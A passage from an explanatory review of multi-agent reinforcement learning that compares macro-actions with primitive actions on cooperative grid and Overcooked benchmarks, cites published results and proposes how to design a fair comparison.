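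The bias can be in the opposite direction in Box Pushing. A team that settles for a nearby small box can have shorter episodes than a team that pushes the big box from farther away.

Computing time is harder to predict. A macro-action learner evaluates its policy network less often and trains on fewer entries because its record is squeezed. But the simulator has to run a controller at every step, and a route planner in a crowded kitchen may have to recalculate often. The published comparisons don't include training times for either method, so a designer can't use them to tell which is cheaper to train.

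### How strong a primitive-action team can be

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested primitive actions much more broadly in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, running eleven algorithms on a range of cooperative tasks. They also released PyMARLzoo+, a library that includes Capture Target and Box Pushing.

They reported no results for Capture Target or Box Pushing, so their study doesn't show whether a stronger learner with primitive actions would have solved them. The library's versions of these tasks also differ from the originals. According to the appendix to *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, both use a 6 by 6 grid with a limit of 60 steps. The target in Capture Target moves away from the agents by default, and the robots in Box Pushing start in random positions.

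The study's Overcooked results are for the soup game, not the salad task. Two cooks play instead of three, both see the whole kitchen, and they earn 20 points for each soup they deliver and nothing for the steps before delivery. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each of five runs for six of the algorithms, with training time for the first kitchen.

| Algorithm | Cramped Room, 40 million steps | Asymmetric Advantages, 100 million steps | Coordination Ring, 100 million steps | Hours for Cramped Room |
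|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 286.8 | 487.8 | 0.1 | 10 |
| MAPPO | 280.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14 |
| EOI | 280.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 39 |
| CDS | 186.7 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 60 |
| QPLEX | 86.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59 |
| QMIX | 0.0 | 300.0 | 0.0 | 42 |

MAA2C, an actor-critic method with a central critic, delivered about 14 soups per episode in the first kitchen and 24 in the second. Primitive actions can therefore solve a long cooperative task with rare rewards, at least when both agents see everything and can train for tens of millions of steps. By comparison, even 100,000 episodes of the salad task, at up to 200 steps each, would total at most 20 million steps. The step counts in the table are training budgets, so MAA2C may have learned to deliver soups well before training ended.

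None of the ten algorithms with a reported result solved Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to carry things around a central obstacle. Macro-actions would be an obvious thing to try in a kitchen like that, where so many algorithms fail with primitive actions.

In the second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline. MAPPO is usually considered a strong one, and its listed settings differ from MAA2C's only in the parts that PPO adds, yet it delivered almost nothing there. A researcher who had tested macro-actions only against MAPPO would have wrongly concluded that primitive actions don't work in that kitchen.

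Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used settings that earlier researchers had recommended, without tuning them for each task. They say preliminary trials showed no significant differences, but the results are so uneven that some of the zeros may come from poor settings.

### Exploration aids and larger grids

If macro-actions mainly help agents explore, a fair comparison should include baselines that also help agents explore. Four of the eleven algorithms have such help built in. For example, EOI adds a reward to MAA2C for agents that behave differently from one another. CDS builds on QPLEX and encourages diversity while letting agents share useful experience.

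These additions often made performance worse. EOI matched MAA2C in Cramped Room but delivered almost no soup in Asymmetric Advantages. CDS improved on QPLEX in both kitchens. The other two, MASER and EMC, scored zero in every kitchen for which Papadopoulos and colleagues reported a result. The researchers attribute this to both methods using estimated values to decide where to explore, which leads them to explore the wrong places when rewards are very rare. Adding an exploration aid therefore doesn't guarantee a strong baseline, so it is worth also testing the same learner without it.

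The same study has results for Level-Based Foraging, where agents had to cooperate to collect food. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps, and collecting all the food earned a return of 1. With three agents and two food items on an 8 by 8 grid, MAA2C averaged 0.98 and QMIX 0.94. On a 30 by 30 grid with seven agents and four items, MAA2C still averaged 0.71. But on an 11 by 11 grid with three agents and two items, QMIX averaged 0.08 and every other algorithm averaged zero.

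So a large grid alone doesn't make primitive actions fail. Foraging agents know their own coordinates and those of any food within sight, and on the 30 by 30 grid they could see seven cells in each direction. A Box Pushing robot on a grid of the same size sees one cell and doesn't know where it is. The tasks and learners also differ in other ways, but this contrast makes it more likely that missing information caused some of the failures in Box Pushing.

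No comparison here gives foraging agents hand-written macro-actions. The evidence for longer actions in that task comes from the discovered joint options described earlier.

### Whether the benchmarks demand coordination

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the team can do well without coordinating. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined this in 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained agents with IPPO and MAPPO, with and without recurrent networks, then looked at what the agents relied on.

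One test was whether a memory helped. It compared the returns of matched runs with and without a recurrent network, and it also required evidence that agents used their history when they chose actions. Three other tests measured how much agents' behaviour depended on one another. The simplest of these asks how much agent $i$'s action reveals about agent $j$'s action in the same step, once the current observations of both are known:

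$$I(A^i; A^j \mid O^i, O^j)$$

When two robots face the big box and each pushes half the time, the mutual information between their actions is zero if they decide independently, and they push together in a quarter of all steps. If they always push or wait together, the mutual information is 1 bit, and they push together in half of all steps. Neither robot can see the other's choice, so they can match their actions this way only by using something they share from the past, such as a count of the steps since the episode began.

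The other measures ask whether one agent's private information helps predict a teammate's action, and whether its past behaviour does.

| Finding in trained agents | MPE | Overcooked | OvercookedV2 | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory raises returns | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 | 16 of 37 |
| A teammate's information helps predict actions | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 26 of 37 |
| Agents' actions in the same step are linked | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 | 24 of 37 |
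| A teammate's past helps predict actions | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 30 of 37 |

MPE, a set of small navigation and communication tasks, was the only group in which every scenario passed every test. In the original Overcooked scenarios, agents' actions were linked within a step, but agents seldom responded to what a teammate had done earlier. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled into rigid habits about who stands where. OvercookedV2 hides some information from each agent, and all 11 of its scenarios showed signs of agents responding to one another over time.

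The threshold for the three measures of dependence is lenient. Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode to estimate what each measure would be by chance, and they counted any value above the shuffled average as dependence. Noise would pass that test about half the time, so a negative finding is more informative than a positive one.

When memory doesn't seem to help, the cause may be the learning algorithm. In the card game Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, memory brought no significant gain. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use memory well.

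Macro-actions can change what a task demands, so the study raises a question about Capture Target, Box Pushing, Level-Based Foraging and the salad task, which it doesn't include. In Box Pushing, a robot using primitive actions needs memory to know where it is. But if both robots start at fixed positions equally far from the big box, they can use macro-actions to go to it and push, arriving together and earning the full team reward without using their observations.

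A high return in that version shows that the robots found the plan, but not that they can adapt to each other. If one robot starts three steps farther away, the same plan ends with one robot pushing alone, unless the other notices or learns to wait. Hong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they randomised the kitchens in the salad task, where methods that had looked alike then performed differently.

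### Designing a fair test

Researchers can test whether longer actions help a particular team by comparing several versions of it that differ in one respect at a time.

| Version | Who finds the route | When an agent chooses again |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | The learner | Every step |
| Primitive actions with a map | The learner, given the positions that the controllers use | Every step |
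| Repeated primitive actions | The learner | After a set number of steps |
| Macro-actions that agents can drop at any time | The controller | Every step |
| Macro-actions only | The controller | When the macro-action ends |
| Macro-actions and one-step actions | The controller or the learner | When the action ends |

Comparing the first two versions shows how much the extra information helps. The two versions that use only macro-actions have the same controllers, so any difference between them comes from committing to an action. If agents do just as well when they choose again at every step, the team is benefiting from good controllers and doesn't need long actions. The last version shows whether adding one-step actions improves the final policy enough to justify a larger set of choices.

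Repeating primitive actions tests whether persistence alone is enough, without a controller that can navigate. In Box Pushing, repeating every action four times would make turning useless, because four left turns leave the robot facing the way it started. With a repeat of two, the robot could only turn around. The simplest solution is to repeat only the forward move. In Overcooked, repeating a move three times against a cutting board chops the vegetable, so even this control condition includes a little of the task knowledge built into the macro-action.

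#### Budgets and baselines

Every version should get the same number of simulator steps, fixed before the runs begin and including any steps the agents used to learn their controllers. Recording the number of decisions and the hours of computing is also useful, because the same number of steps can take very different amounts of computing time. In Cramped Room, EMC took 326 hours for the same 40 million steps that MAA2C completed in 10.

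The primitive-action side should include at least one actor-critic method and one value-based method with replay. Based on the results above, MAA2C and QMIX are reasonable starting points, though neither is reliable everywhere. Each should run with and without an exploration aid. Tessera and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each scenario, which is a good approach if both sides get the same number of tuning trials and the final runs use new random seeds.

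PyMARLzoo+ already includes primitive-action versions of Capture Target and Box Pushing. For a comparison, a designer would have to add macro-actions and make the rules match, for instance by stopping the target from running away.

#### How many runs

Five runs are too few when training tends either to succeed or to fail completely. QMIX averaged 300 in Asymmetric Advantages, with an interval of ±300, which suggests that the agents delivered many soups in some runs and none in others. If a method succeeds in half its runs, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 22 percentage points with 5 runs, 11 with 20 and 8 with 40.

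The averaging method also matters. Tessera and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters of runs. This limits the effect of a single odd result, but if only two runs in ten solve a task and the rest score zero, the interquartile mean is zero. Plotting one point per run avoids this problem.

#### Grid sizes and starting positions

The test should cover several grid sizes, including one so small that macro-actions shouldn't help. If they still do much better there, the advantage probably comes from the knowledge built into their controllers. The time limit should grow with the grid. Sixty steps are plenty on a 6 by 6 grid, but on a 30 by 30 grid, reaching a box halfway up and pushing it home may take 30 steps, which leaves little room for mistakes.

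The designer should vary the starting positions and reserve some for testing. The designer can also train each version once without a recurrent network. If the primitive-action team then fails but the macro-action team performs as well as before, the macro-actions have been serving as memory.

#### Speed, return and joint success

A single average return mixes up things that a designer may care about separately. With the original Box Pushing rewards and a discount factor of 0.98, a team that delivers the big box after $T$ steps earns

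$$100 \times 0.98^{T-1} - 5\left(1 - 0.98^{T}\right)$$

The second term is the discounted sum of the step penalties. An 11-step plan has a return of about 80.7 and a 30-step plan 53.4, so returns on grids of different sizes are comparable only as a share of the best possible return on each grid.

Even on one grid, average return may not distinguish a slow team from an unreliable one. Suppose one team always delivers the big box but takes 30 steps. Another takes only 11 steps when it succeeds, but in one episode out of three it fails and wanders until the 60-step limit. Both have an average return of about 53. The first team coordinates reliably and could learn a shorter route, while the second has a coordination problem.

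It's better to report three numbers. Learning speed is the number of simulator steps until the team first reaches a chosen success rate and stays there. Final return, as a share of the best possible return, measures how good the policy is. Joint success is the proportion of test episodes in which the agents complete the part of the task that requires more than one of them, such as delivering the big box or reaching the target in the same step. In Box Pushing, it also helps to report the number of lone pushes per episode, which shows whether a team fails because its agents don't reach the box or because they don't wait for each other.
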